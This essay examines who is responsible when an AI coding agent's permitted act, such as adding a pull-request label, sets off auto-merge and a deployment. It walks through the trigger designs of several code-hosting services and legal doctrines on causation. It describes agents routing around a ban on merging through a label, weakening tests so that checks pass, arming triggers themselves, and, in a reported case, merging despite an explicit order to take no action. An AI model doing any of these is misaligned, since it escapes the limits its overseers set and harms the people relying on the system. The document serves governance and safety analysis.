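# Responsibility when AI agents act by meeting the conditions of automated triggers

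## What it means to act through a trigger

Software often acts without anyone giving a command at that moment. A bank pays a standing order on the first of the month, and a company's servers install a new version of its product as soon as the tests pass. A trigger is the standing rule that makes a system carry out such an action when stated conditions hold. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Agents can set off triggers too, and so can bring about things they have no permission to do directly.

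Companies usually restrict what their agents may do. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a paper on agents in software delivery, describes this as bounded autonomy, in which agents work within approval structures that people govern. Triggers make it unclear how far those bounds extend. Rules on permission, supervision, blame and liability might cover only the actions an agent commands itself, or also what other systems do because the agent met their conditions.

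### The running example

A company keeps its product's code in a shared store called the repository. The official version is the main branch. Anyone working on a change does so in a separate copy, also called a branch, and pushes (uploads) edits to it. When the change is ready, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the main branch after checks and review. A status check shows the result of an automatic test on the proposal, green for a pass and red for a failure. Merging the pull request accepts the change into the main branch. A CI/CD pipeline then automatically tests the change (continuous integration) and releases it to the servers that customers use (continuous delivery or deployment).

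An AI coding agent in this repository may push to its own branches and add labels (short tags for sorting) to pull requests, but it may not merge or deploy. Commercial agents have similar limits. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes an agent that can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/". All required checks still apply.

Someone at the company has set up a bot, a small program with its own account, that turns on auto-merge for any pull request labelled "safe-update". Auto-merge is a trigger that merges a pull request once its required reviews and checks have passed, according to *Automatically merging a pull request* by GitHub, a widely used service for hosting repositories. This repository requires tests to pass but doesn't require human review. Someone else has set up the pipeline so that every merge to the main branch starts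 a deployment, and every deployment runs any new migrations, which are scripts that change the database's structure.

The agent's task is to remove unused code. Its change includes a migration that deletes a database column the agent has classed as unused. The agent pushes the change, opens a pull request and adds the label that triggers a bot to turn on auto-merge. The tests pass, the change merges, the deployment starts and the migration runs. The billing program then stops working because it was still reading from the deleted column.

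Each link in this chain has real examples. GitHub's documentation shows a workflow that starts when someone applies a "deploy" label. At the University of Cambridge, one bot sets routine updates to merge automatically, and a second bot gives the approval that a person would otherwise have to give. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes an AI agent that rates the risk of each pull request at the web-hosting company and approves the low-risk ones. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied 786 merged pull requests, 657 of which involved agents, at Bashi AI, a London startup where a push to the production branch deploys automatically.

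The agent's push and the deletion of the column used different accounts' permissions. A program proves its identity with a token, a secret string that represents an account and carries its permissions. The agent's token covers pushing and labelling, so the push and the label are direct actions, which are effects the agent produces by its own command, using a permission it holds. The merge ran on the bot's token and the deletion on the pipeline's, and the agent has never held either token. The merge and the deletion are triggered actions, which are effects that another system produces because the agent met a trigger's conditions.

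The trigger owner is the person or organisation that set up the trigger or has the power to change it. The example has at least two trigger owners, one for the bot and one for the pipeline, and each may be unaware of what the other has built. Arming a trigger means switching it on so that it fires when its conditions are met. In the example, a person armed the bot, which arms auto-merge for each labelled pull request.

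"May not merge" can also mean either that the agent's token lacks the power to merge, or that the token has the power but somebody has told the agent not to use it. Instructions alone are a weak safeguard. Manji describes an agent that the startup had launched only for research, with an explicit order to report and take no action. It still merged two pull requests, through an account that had the power to merge. In the running example, the token lacks that power, so the agent can cause a merge only through a trigger.

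### Five cases

The column disappears in all five versions below, which differ in what the agent knew and what it did to the trigger's conditions. Saying that an agent "knows" of a trigger means only that information about the trigger is available to the model and affects what it does.

- Case 1 (unaware): the agent has no information that the label does anything except sort pull requests. Its plan assumes that a person will look at the change before it goes anywhere.
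- Case 2 (intended): the agent knows that the label leads to a merge, and applies it to the kind of change the trigger owner had in mind.
- Case 3 (detour): the agent cannot merge directly, because that route is forbidden to it, and adds the label in order to get the same merge another way.
- Case 4 (faked condition): a test fails because the billing program still needs the column. The agent weakens the test until it passes, and auto-merge fires on a green check that no longer means anything.
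- Case 5 (self-armed): the bot's rule was switched off. The agent switches it on, then adds the label.

The cases can overlap, since an agent might arm a trigger and fake its condition in the same afternoon.

These cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, has a category for Case 1, "honest mistakes", in which the agent misjudges how far an action reaches and, for example, takes a shared resource for a test one. The company's incident log also includes an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, which Anthropic attributes to overeagerness, meaning initiative beyond what the user intended. An outsider who saw only the commands might have trouble telling whether the agent was mistaken or overeager.

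In Case 2 and Case 3, the agent can apply the same label to the same pull request. The cases differ only in the agent's reason, and the best evidence of that reason is usually an earlier refusal or instruction. When the safety system in Anthropic's Claude Code blocks an action, it returns an instruction to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. This instruction is sensible, but the agent must still work out whether applying a permitted label is a safer path or a way around the block.

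Case 4 is a familiar problem. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software-security organisation, describes agents making checks pass by deleting failing tests, weakening what the tests assert, or replacing the code under test with a stand-in. A false pass can also occur without any faking. At Bashi AI, a merge script read a summary status instead of the required check and recorded four merges as passing when they had not passed. The trigger owner loses the same protection either way, but in Case 4 the agent helps produce the false signal.

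For Case 5, Manji examined 317 merges made through the technical lead's account at Bashi AI between 28 September and 16 October 2026, and found that an agent session had armed auto-merge in 24 of them. The sessions were probably not trying to get round a ban, because the account they used could merge directly, and sessions did so in 262 other cases. Agents therefore arm triggers in ordinary work. An agent without merge permission would have to find a less restricted trigger, such as one controlled by a bot's settings file, because GitHub restricts auto-merge to users with permission to merge (*Pull request auto-merge is now generally available*, 2021).

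### What "treat alike" can mean

A proposal to treat triggered actions like direct ones could concern any of four questions: whether the agent needs permission, whether the effect is recorded as its act, whether anyone is to blame, and who pays. Treating the two kinds of action alike on one question does not require treating them alike on the others.

Treating triggered actions like direct ones would mean that an agent needs permission to deploy before it adds a label that triggers a deployment. Claude Code already works partly this way. In its automatic mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier by default blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, or from posting a comment that is itself a command to automation, such as a bot's "/merge". Anthropic adds in its configuration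 guide that pushing to a branch with a name like "production" can count as a production deployment. The principle is to judge an action by its real-world impact rather than by the text of the command.

The equal treatment is incomplete, though. The same defaults allow a push to the main branch, subject to checks on its content, even though that push starts a deployment in many companies. The rule about commands covers comments but not the label in the running example, which has the same effect.

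When GitHub's Copilot agent pushes a change, the automated workflows do not start by default until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) explains that approval is required because workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. It also introduces a setting that lets administrators skip the approval.

A log can be accurate and still mislead. In the running example, it would show a label from the agent, a merge from the bot and a deployment from the pipeline. Each entry would be true, but none would connect the agent to the lost column. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), a study of coding agents' pull requests, examined 54 merges that the logs attributed to automation. In 33 of them, a human had finished reviewing before the bot merged, so the log showed how the change was merged but omitted the person who had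 accepted it. A log can also attribute an agent's action to a person. At Bashi AI, the platform attributed agents' merges to the technical lead, whose account they used, and Manji could not establish from any record who had decided on them. To record a triggered action as the agent's act, a log would need an entry linking every step from that act to the result, and neither kind of log has one.

Blame requires someone who can answer for what happened. OWASP holds that every AI-made change must have a human owner, and that the developer who accepts and commits the code is responsible for it. In the running example no developer accepted the change, so the remaining candidates are whoever assigned the task, the two trigger owners, and whoever decided that this repository needed no human review. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) takes two ideas from earlier writers that describe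 what can go wrong here. A responsibility gap opens when a system's behaviour is too unpredictable for its operator to be fairly held responsible, and the machine cannot bear responsibility either. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control. The person who typed "clear out the unused code" seems at risk of being blamed in this way.

The agent has no money, so some person or company bears the loss, and contracts may specify which. Farrag and Saber quote the terms of Cursor, a coding tool, which make the user solely responsible for the effects of a feature that runs AI-written code without manual review. They doubt that this wording covers an agent that approves a pull request. The wording seems even less likely to cover a merge bot that the customer built.

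Permission is part of an oversight framework, the rules that apply before or during an action, which also include approvals and monitoring. An accountability framework applies after the action and consists of records, blame, discipline and legal liability, so a court judgment, for example, cannot stop a migration that has already run. Farrag and Saber use the governance scholar Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. An approval button does not meet any part of this definition.

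Farrag and Saber read the documentation of four coding agents and eighteen policy documents from seven providers, and found that the platform controls and the contract terms do not refer to each other. Nothing in the documentation they collected describes a record showing that the user did the checking that the terms require. A company can therefore remove human review from its merge process while its contract still makes it responsible for checking the output.

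### The pull in each direction

If rules covered only direct actions, a ban on merging would prevent very little, because an agent could still cause a merge by adding a label. VGV's *Auto-Merge PRs*, the manual for one merge bot, tells administrators to choose carefully whose pull requests the bot will accept, since anyone on the list can get a change merged without human review whenever the checks pass. An agent on that list can effectively merge. A ban on deploying would prevent even less where a push to the production branch deploys automatically, as at Bashi AI. The trigger is the ordinary route to deployment there, so a rule limited to direct deployment would miss nearly every deployment.

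Full equality also has problems. A push can set off tests, messages, deployments and whatever else people have attached to it, and they can attach more at any time. The label "safe-update" may have been harmless until somebody built the bot. Under full equality, that person's work would turn every agent's permission to add labels into a power to deploy, possibly without the agent knowing. Asking a human to approve every act that might trigger something else would not solve this well, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts.

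Treating triggered and direct actions alike is hardest to defend for blame. It would blame the agent in Case 1, which could not have foreseen the deletion, as much as an agent that deleted the column by its own command. It would also draw attention away from the trigger owners, who made a label and a set of tests the only safeguards between a pull request and the production database. Equal treatment is easier to defend for permission, because a company can block an action without deciding whether the agent was at fault. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, from an honest mistake to a goal of its own, and its defence against all of them is to block the action.

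## How auto-merge and pipeline triggers work

In the running example, the agent's label led to a deleted column only because someone had allowed auto-merge in the repository, the bot had permission to turn it on for the pull request, and the bot's merge counted as an event that can start a deployment. Code-hosting services differ on these points, so a permitted act such as adding a label can have more far-reaching effects on some services than on others.

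### Auto-merge on GitHub

According to GitHub's *Managing auto-merge for pull requests in your repository*, someone with maintainer permissions first allows auto-merge for the whole repository, which merges nothing by itself. Anyone with write permission can then enable it on a single pull request. That person picks a merge method and, for two of the methods, also writes the merge message and chooses the author's email address. GitHub therefore treats the later merge as the act of whoever enabled it, even if that person is away when the tests finish.

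Write permission normally also covers pushing to the repository's branches. The agent in the running example pushes branches, so it may well have write permission. If so, it can enable auto-merge itself unless the company adds a further restriction, such as a rule about who may merge into the main branch.

GitHub shows the auto-merge option only on pull requests that cannot merge yet, for example because a required review is missing or a required check is still running. Once enabled, auto-merge waits only for required reviews and checks, so a failing test blocks the merge only if somebody has marked it as required. For this reason, GitHub's guide to automating Dependabot, its bot for updating third-party code, tells users to turn on required checks. In the running example, a test of the billing program protects the column only if that test is required.

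People with write permission and the pull request's author can turn off auto-merge. In the running example, the agent opened the pull request, so it can cancel a merge that it had no permission to start. If it learns what the label does before the tests finish, it can stop the deletion by turning off auto-merge.

GitHub disables auto-merge when someone without write permission pushes new changes to the pull request or changes its base branch, the branch it would merge into. GitHub says this prevents unexpected changes from being merged. Without the rule, an outsider could propose a harmless change, wait for a maintainer to enable auto-merge, and then add something harmful while the tests ran. An outsider may still bring in the latest changes from the base branch without disabling auto-merge, unless they cause a conflict that someone has to resolve by hand. GitHub added that condition because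 an outsider could create a conflict deliberately and hide unreviewed code in the resolution.

The rule doesn't cover changes from accounts with write permission. If the agent has write permission, the bot could enable auto-merge on a pull request that only tidies up comments, and auto-merge would stay enabled even if the agent then pushed the migration that deletes the column. Whoever enables auto-merge on GitHub is in effect vouching for anything that anyone with write permission adds before the merge. If the repository requires no review, the tests are the only remaining check.

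### Three other designs

Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, ties arming to one version of the code. According to its *Auto-Merge Pull Requests*, any change to the pull request's branch disarms auto-merge, whoever makes it, and so does bringing in the latest changes from the main branch. This is meant to stop a request made for an earlier version from merging code added later. The agent's late migration would therefore disarm the merge, and someone would have to arm it again. But a bot that re-armed auto-merge after every push would remove this protection.

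Two details of the Harness design matter for judging who caused a merge. Switching off auto-merge for a repository does not cancel it on pull requests where it is already active, so a trigger owner who finds a problem and changes the setting may not prevent the merge. The system also re-checks a pull request only when something happens to it, such as a new approval or a test result. Suppose a rule requires three approvals, a pull request has two, and an administrator lowers the requirement to two. The pull request does not merge at that moment. The next test result may trigger the merge, although the administrator's edit made it possible. The last event before a merge can therefore be a poor guide to who caused it.

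Enabling auto-merge can also merge a pull request immediately, because Harness first attempts a merge and completes it if the pull request already meets every requirement. An agent that is allowed to enable auto-merge but not to merge could in practice do both.

GitLab, another hosting service, calls pull requests merge requests. According to GitLab's *Auto-merge*, anyone with the role of Developer, Maintainer or Owner can arm auto-merge, and the merge request's author can also cancel it while the pipeline is still running. A person or program can arm auto-merge by adding an option to the push command, so an agent with the Developer role can push changes and arm auto-merge in a single command.

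GitLab's list of conditions is longer than GitHub's and includes the resolution of all discussions. A reviewer who comments after auto-merge is enabled therefore blocks the merge until the discussion is resolved. New commits cancel auto-merge so that the new changes receive a review. If a test fails, however, the author can run it again, and the merge goes ahead if the second attempt succeeds. Some tests fail at random, so this is often reasonable. An agent that re-ran a test until it happened to pass would fall between Case 2 (intended) and Case 4 (faked condition), because it would have made the green check less informative without changing any code.

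*Auto-merge should not be reset on push*, a proposal on GitLab's issue tracker, argues that a new push should not cancel auto-merge and that the project's existing checks should decide whether the new version merges. It also describes a long-term plan in which auto-merge "just happens" instead of being something a user does. GitLab's current documentation still describes the cancellation. If GitLab carried out the plan, nobody would turn on auto-merge for an individual merge, so the remaining candidates for responsibility would be those who wrote the project's settings and whoever met the last condition.

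Prow, the automation used by the Kubernetes project (an open-source system for running software across many servers), already works in roughly this way. Its merging component, Tide, has a standing search, and any pull request that matches the search is a candidate for merging. The format in Prow's *Configuring Tide* allows a search like this one:

```yaml
queries:
- repos: [example/shop]
  labels: [lgtm, approved]
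  missingLabels: [do-not-merge/hold]
```

Tide searches for matching pull requests every minute by default. Before merging one, it checks that the required tests pass against the latest version of the main branch, re-running them if necessary. If the administrators have required no tests, a pull request only has to match the search to be merged.

The two labels stand for human judgements. "Lgtm" is short for "looks good to me", and a reviewer adds it by commenting "/lgtm", according to Prow's *Plugins*. The author of a pull request cannot give the label but can withdraw it, and a bot removes it when a new commit arrives. The "approved" label needs "/approve" comments from people listed as approvers for every file the change touches. The safe-update label in the running example has none of these protections, because the author can attach it and it stays in place when the code changes.

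Even Prow's labels are only as reliable as the control over who can attach them. Tide's search can filter pull requests by author and required labels, but not by who attached a label. An agent with a general permission to add labels might attach "lgtm" directly, bypassing the usual comment and the check on who wrote it. A project that relies on this design would have to withhold that permission from its agents, even if adding labels looks harmless.

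Prow's *Maintainer's Guide to Tide* advises projects not to let humans or other bots merge, because every merge invalidates the tests then running on other pull requests. As a result, nearly every merge carries the name of one bot, and an investigator has to search the comments for the people behind it. Tide records the tests it starts and the merges it makes, but it keeps this history in memory and may lose it on a restart unless an administrator sets up permanent storage. The project keeps a better record of approvers, listing them in files in the repository instead of using GitHub's teams because only changes to the files leave an audit log.

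### When an automated act can start another

The running example also includes a deployment, which an event trigger starts. On GitHub, such triggers are usually part of GitHub Actions, its automation service. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists events, such as a push or a new label, and the jobs to run when one of them occurs. Whether an event starts a workflow depends partly on whose token was used to cause the event.

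GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* demonstrates this with a pair of workflows that differ only in the token. Each one adds the label "triage" to every new issue, an issue being an entry in the repository's list of bugs and tasks. In shortened form, the first is:

```yaml
on:
  issues: {types: [opened]}
jobs:
  add_label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE_URL" --add-label "triage"
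        env:
          ISSUE_URL: ${{ github.event.issue.html_url }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.MY_TOKEN }}
```

MY_TOKEN is a personal access token, which a person creates and which represents that person's account. The second workflow replaces the last line:

```yaml
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
```

GITHUB_TOKEN is the built-in token that GitHub supplies to workflows. The workflow runs the same command and puts the same label on the issue whether it uses this token or a personal one, but other workflows triggered by new labels start only when it uses the personal token.

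GitHub's reason is practical. A workflow that pushes code could otherwise start itself again with every push and never stop. The rule has two exceptions:

- The events "workflow_dispatch" and "repository_dispatch" always start workflows. A program sends them in order to start a workflow, so they are requests and not side effects.
- Opening, reopening or adding commits to a pull request creates workflow runs, but the runs wait until a user with write access approves them. Other pull request events, including labelling, editing and closing, start nothing.

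The second exception dates from June 2026. Before then, workflows did not run on pull requests opened by the built-in bot, and GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) notes that people could accidentally merge these changes without any tests. These workflows need approval because they may have access to sensitive information, which generated code should not reach automatically.

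Together, the rule and its first exception let an automated program start another by explicitly requesting it, but mostly not by doing something that happens to trigger it. This is close to the distinction between direct and triggered actions. However, GitHub made the rule to prevent loops, and anyone can get around it by supplying a different token. GitHub recommends this to users who want one workflow to trigger another, using either a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App, which is a program registered with GitHub under its own name.

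### Which tokens the running example needs

For the label to lead to the loss of the column, the agent's account and the bot's account must each use a token that can start workflows. The table covers the case where the tests, the bot and the deployment are all GitHub Actions workflows.

| Step | Under the built-in token | Under a personal or app token |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the pull request | The tests wait for a person's approval | The tests start |
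| The agent adds the label | The label appears and the bot does not start | The bot starts and arms auto-merge |
| The bot's armed merge goes through | The code merges and no deployment starts | The code merges and the deployment starts |

An agent using the built-in token would therefore be stopped twice, first because the tests would still be waiting and then because its label would trigger nothing. With a personal or app token, it would get past both points. The example omits the type of token, even though this determines whether the agent's permission to add labels also lets it deploy.

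The last row comes from a real failure. Black Marble's *GitHub Events not being triggered for auto-merged Dependabot PRs* describes a website whose repository had a workflow that used the built-in token to approve Dependabot's updates and enable auto-merge on them. The updates merged, but the site did not redeploy. The workflow that should have deleted each update's temporary test site did not run either, so the test sites accumulated until they reached the hosting limit and later pull requests failed. Switching the workflow to a GitHub App's token fixed both problems. The switch did not change the code or the conditions for merging, but it made every automatic merge trigger a deployment. A trigger owner who made the same repair in the running example might not realise that it expanded what the agent could cause.

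Actions taken with the built-in token can also trigger programs outside GitHub Actions. In an old forum thread, *Push doesn't trigger workflow action in an open PR*, amete reported that a push made from inside a workflow didn't start the repository's GitHub tests but did start Travis, a separate testing service connected to the same repository. If the bot in the running example is an outside service that receives notifications from GitHub, it may well be notified of the agent's label whichever token the agent uses.

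The token also determines whose name goes on the action. GitHub attributes actions taken with the built-in token to the github-actions[bot] account, those taken with an app's token to the app, and those taken with a personal access token to the person who created it. If a company gives its agent an employee's personal token to get a pipeline working, the agent's actions with that token appear under the employee's name, as happened to the technical lead at Bashi AI.

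### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub treats Copilot's cloud agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project, instead of applying the ordinary token rules for starting tests. The project's members should look at the agent's code before workflows run on it, so the workflows wait until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

The wait comes before the tests because testing a change means running it. Copilot needs only permission to push, but the code it pushed would run with whatever permissions the workflow has. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the folder that contains the workflow files. An agent that edits those files may be changing the triggers themselves, as in Case 5 (self-armed).

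Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to remove the wait for approval, which GitHub acknowledges slows down finding out whether Copilot's work passes the tests. In its instructions for the setting, GitHub warns that running workflows without approval "may allow unreviewed code written by Copilot to gain write access" to the repository, or to reach the secrets that its workflows use. An administrator who switches off the approval has therefore at least had the chance to read an explicit description of the triggered action that might follow, which few trigger owners get.

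In July 2026, GitHub began holding workflow runs in public repositories when it identifies them as potentially malicious, with no setup needed from administrators. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that someone with write access must approve a held run before it can proceed. They must do this while logged in to GitHub's website, which should make it harder for a program that holds only a token to approve its own run.

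If a GitHub repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer must approve it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* lists no exception for administrators.

The rule makes the requester something like a co-author. Requiring one approval is meant to ensure that a second person looks at each change, and without the rule one person could both request a change and approve it. Microsoft's wording is slightly stricter, saying that the requester cannot approve the pull request at all, but the effect on the approval count is the same. Any user with write permission can use the button that starts the workflows. This seems to include the requester, who may therefore be able to run workflows on a change even though their approval of it would not count. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires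 no approvals, as in the running example.

The second reviewer may no longer be a person. Since August 2026, GitHub has let Copilot's code review, a separate feature that comments on proposed changes, automatically review pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. The following month, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview in which Copilot's approval can count toward the required number. The feature is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. Neither announcement rules out Copilot approving a change that its own agent wrote. If GitHub allows this, an administrator could let Copilot's approval satisfy a rule meant to require a second person.

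There may not be a human requester either. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, users can set up automations that trigger Copilot on a schedule or in response to an event, such as someone opening an issue. The closest thing to a requester is then presumably the person who set up the automation, perhaps months earlier.

GitHub has made Copilot's part in a change easier to see. Since April 2026 the agent has signed its commits (saved sets of changes). According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), the signature confirms that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it. Signing also lets Copilot contribute to repositories that accept only signed commits, where it could not previously contribute. Microsoft adds that each commit lists the developer who assigned the task as a co-author. GitHub used to credit Copilot alone in release notes,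 which list the changes in a new version. It now credits the requesting developer "with" Copilot, according to *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026).

GitHub presents the new co-author credit as recognition for the developer's work, but it could also help identify someone to blame. GitHub's *Application card* already makes users responsible for reviewing and validating what the agent produces. None of these entries covers the later steps. A signed commit with a named co-author identifies who wrote the migration and who asked for it, but not who enabled the auto-merge that sent it to the production database.

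### Words that take effect on merging

Ordinary text can also meet a trigger's condition. GitHub's *Linking a pull request to an issue* lists nine closing keywords, all forms of "close", "fix" and "resolve". If a pull request's description contains "Closes #10", GitHub closes issue 10 when the pull request merges into the repository's default branch. The keyword has no effect if the pull request targets any other branch. A keyword in a commit message also works, but GitHub then does not list the pull request as linked to the issue, so people following the issue get less warning.

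A keyword can also refer to another pull request, which then closes when the first is merged. tianpan.co's *The Pull Request Your Coding Agent Opened That Closed a Real One* gives the example of an agent that reads an old comment, concludes that its work replaces a colleague's pull request, and writes "Closes #1247" in its own pull request's description. Someone merges the agent's change twenty minutes later, and the colleague's pull request closes with seventy-two review comments on it. The post gives no details identifying a real incident, but GitHub's documented rule would produce this result.

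The agent in that story writes a sentence, as it does for every pull request, and the sentence takes effect when someone else merges. The agent never issues a command to close anything. This could be Case 1 (unaware) if the agent meant only to mention the older work, or Case 2 if it meant to close it, and the text would be the same either way.

GitLab instructs users to check which issues a merge will close before they set auto-merge, and the list cannot change afterwards. A bot that sets auto-merge would skip this check unless its owner had built one in. In the running example, the agent could therefore close a colleague's issue through the same label that deploys its migration. In the tianpan.co story, the only trace of what happened in the merged commit is the line "Closed by #1893", which doesn't identify the agent that wrote the keyword or the person who merged the change.

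## Proximate cause and acts that come in between

Even with a complete record of who wrote what and who merged it, we would still have to decide whether the lost column counts as the agent's doing. Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem among people, where one person starts a chain of events, something else happens in between, and harm follows. Their rules do not bind an AI agent, because nobody can sue or prosecute it, but they do apply to the people and companies around it. They are also a well-tested way to decide when to attribute a result to whoever started the chain.

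### But-for cause and proximate cause

According to Simester's *Causation in (Criminal) Law* (2017), most legal academics analyze causation in two steps. They usually ask first whether the result would have happened without the act. If it would not, the act is a but-for cause. They then ask whether the act is also a proximate cause, meaning that the law considers it close enough to the result to hold whoever acted responsible.

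The but-for test excludes very little. In the running example, the column would have survived if the agent had not added the label, if nobody had built the bot or the pipeline, or if nobody had assigned the task. Simester gives the example of a killer's paternal grandmother. The killing would not have happened without her, but she did not cause it.

Courts decide which causes count in law partly by asking what was foreseeable. In a New Zealand case, a man assaulted a woman and left her unconscious on a beach below the high-water mark, where the tide drowned her. The court held that he had caused her death. Simester thinks he would not have caused it if he had left her above the mark and a freak wave had reached her.

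Responsibility is also limited by the scope of the risk, meaning the kinds of harm that made the conduct wrong. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause*, an American teaching text, gives the example of a boulder that falls on a recklessly speeding car and injures the passenger. The speeding is a but-for cause of the injury, since a slower car would have been somewhere else at that moment. However, falling boulders are not what makes speeding dangerous.

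The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hughes* (2013). Hughes was driving carefully, though without a licence or insurance, when a driver high on heroin swerved into his path and died in the collision. The court held that Hughes had not caused the death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, takes from the case the principle that defendants answer only for the kinds of risk that the prohibition they broke is meant to prevent. Simester thinks the court was wrong, because fault has no bearing on whether one event physically caused another.

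A ban on merging presumably exists to prevent unreviewed code from harming customers, and the loss of the column is that kind of harm. If the deployment had instead restarted a server whose worn-out disk then failed, the label would still be a but-for cause of the failure, but disk failure is not the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent.

For triggers, the limit that matters most is the intervening act, a later act that may end the first actor's responsibility for the result.

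### The squib in the market

In *Scott v Shepherd* (1773), Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house in Somerset. It landed on Yates's stall. A bystander called Willis grabbed it and threw it across the market to protect himself and Yates. It landed among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who also threw it away. It hit Scott in the face as it exploded and put out one of his eyes.

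Most of the judges held Shepherd liable. Chief Justice De Grey did not regard Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they were "acting under a compulsive necessity for their own safety and self-preservation". Justice Nares reasoned that Shepherd had given the squib its power to do harm and that neither of the other men had added to that power.

Justice Blackstone dissented. He thought Shepherd's act was complete when the squib came to rest on Yates's stall, and that each man who threw it later did so by his own judgement. Willis could have brushed the squib to the ground or thrown it out of the open side of the building. The disagreement was partly technical. English law then had separate forms of claim for immediate and consequential injuries, and Blackstone thought Scott had brought the wrong one. He was inclined to think the other claim would have succeeded. For him, whether harm was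 direct or indirect determined how a victim should sue, but not necessarily whether anyone was liable.

A merge bot has much less choice than Willis had, so by De Grey's reasoning the merge continues what the agent began. Blackstone would probably have agreed, because he accepted that someone who lets loose a wild beast is responsible for what it does. His objection was that rational people had intervened, and a bot that checks for a label is not a rational person.

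Nares's reasoning fits the running example less well. The squib could explode without any help from Willis or Ryal, but the agent's migration could not affect the production database until the pipeline used its own token to run it, so the pipeline did add a power to do harm. Anyone who relies on the squib case has to explain why the pipeline's permission makes no difference.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

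The modern principle comes from *Causation in the Law* by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility if the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007).

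*Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on a New Zealand law blog, describes how Kennedy visited a room in his hostel, where Marco Bosque asked him for something to help him sleep. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. To convict Kennedy of unlawful act manslaughter, the prosecution had to prove that he had committed an unlawful act that caused the death. Supplying the heroin was unlawful, but the Lords held that it had not caused Bosque to inject himself, because Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to do it. They also rejected the argument that Kennedy had administered the drug himself. Being close to the act and making it easier were not enough to convict, and the Lords overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a user's arm during the injection.

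The judgment quotes the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who argued that urging people to act may make them much more likely to do so, but does not cause the act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. Meeting the conditions of an automated trigger is much more like putting the kettle on the stove than like urging a person to act.

The Lords recognised exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. In these cases, a later human act may not break the chain of causation.

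*Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that courts do not follow the principle consistently. When a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots the hostage, the officer may be liable for negligence, yet the courts still treat the gunman as a cause of the death, even though the officer's shot was hardly unfree or accidental. The article also questions whether a man craving heroin is a good model of free choice. It favours the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

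On either view, a trigger's firing usually does not break the causal chain. For Hart and Honoré this is because a trigger is not a person, and for Feinberg because its firing is predictable. The two views may lead to different conclusions in Case 1 (unaware), where the agent has no information from which to predict anything.

### How the purpose of a rule changes the answer

Some years before *Kennedy*, the Lords had held a company responsible for pollution despite what may have been a stranger's deliberate act. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), a company kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A low barrier around the tank was meant to contain spills, but the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the barrier. Somebody opened the tap, which had no lock, and the whole tank emptied into the river. Nobody established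 who had opened it, though local people had opposed the business. The company argued that this person had caused the pollution, but the Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing it.

Lord Hoffmann explained in *Empress Car* that the answer to a causal question depends on the rule under which someone is attributing responsibility. Parliament had made it an offence to cause pollution even without knowing of it. Under that rule, he advised, magistrates should ask whether the defendant did something that created the danger, such as keeping a tank full of diesel, and whether someone else's later act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. The defendant escapes liability only if the later act was extraordinary. Magistrates should not ask what *the* cause was, because a vandal and a company can both cause the same spill.

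The High Court of Justice used this test in *Express Ltd. (t/a Express Dairies Distribution) v Environment Agency* (2003). A tyre burst on a milk tanker, the debris sheared off a pipe, and about 4,000 litres of milk escaped. The driver pulled over, apparently for safety, beside a drain that led to a brook. The court held that the company had caused the pollution, because burst tyres are ordinary enough. When it considered a defence for people acting in an emergency, it looked only at the last step, when the driver pulled over, and found that the defence fitted the assumed facts. It traced the chain from a different point for the defence because the defence and the offence had different purposes.

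The Lords in *Kennedy* said that *Empress Car* had not laid down general rules on causation. Civil law is also more willing than criminal law to hold a person responsible when someone else's deliberate act comes in between. Simester cites a decorator who left a client's front door unlocked for two hours and had to pay for what a thief took. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, juries in criminal cases may apply common sense to causation, as long as they understand that the purpose is to attribute legal responsibility.

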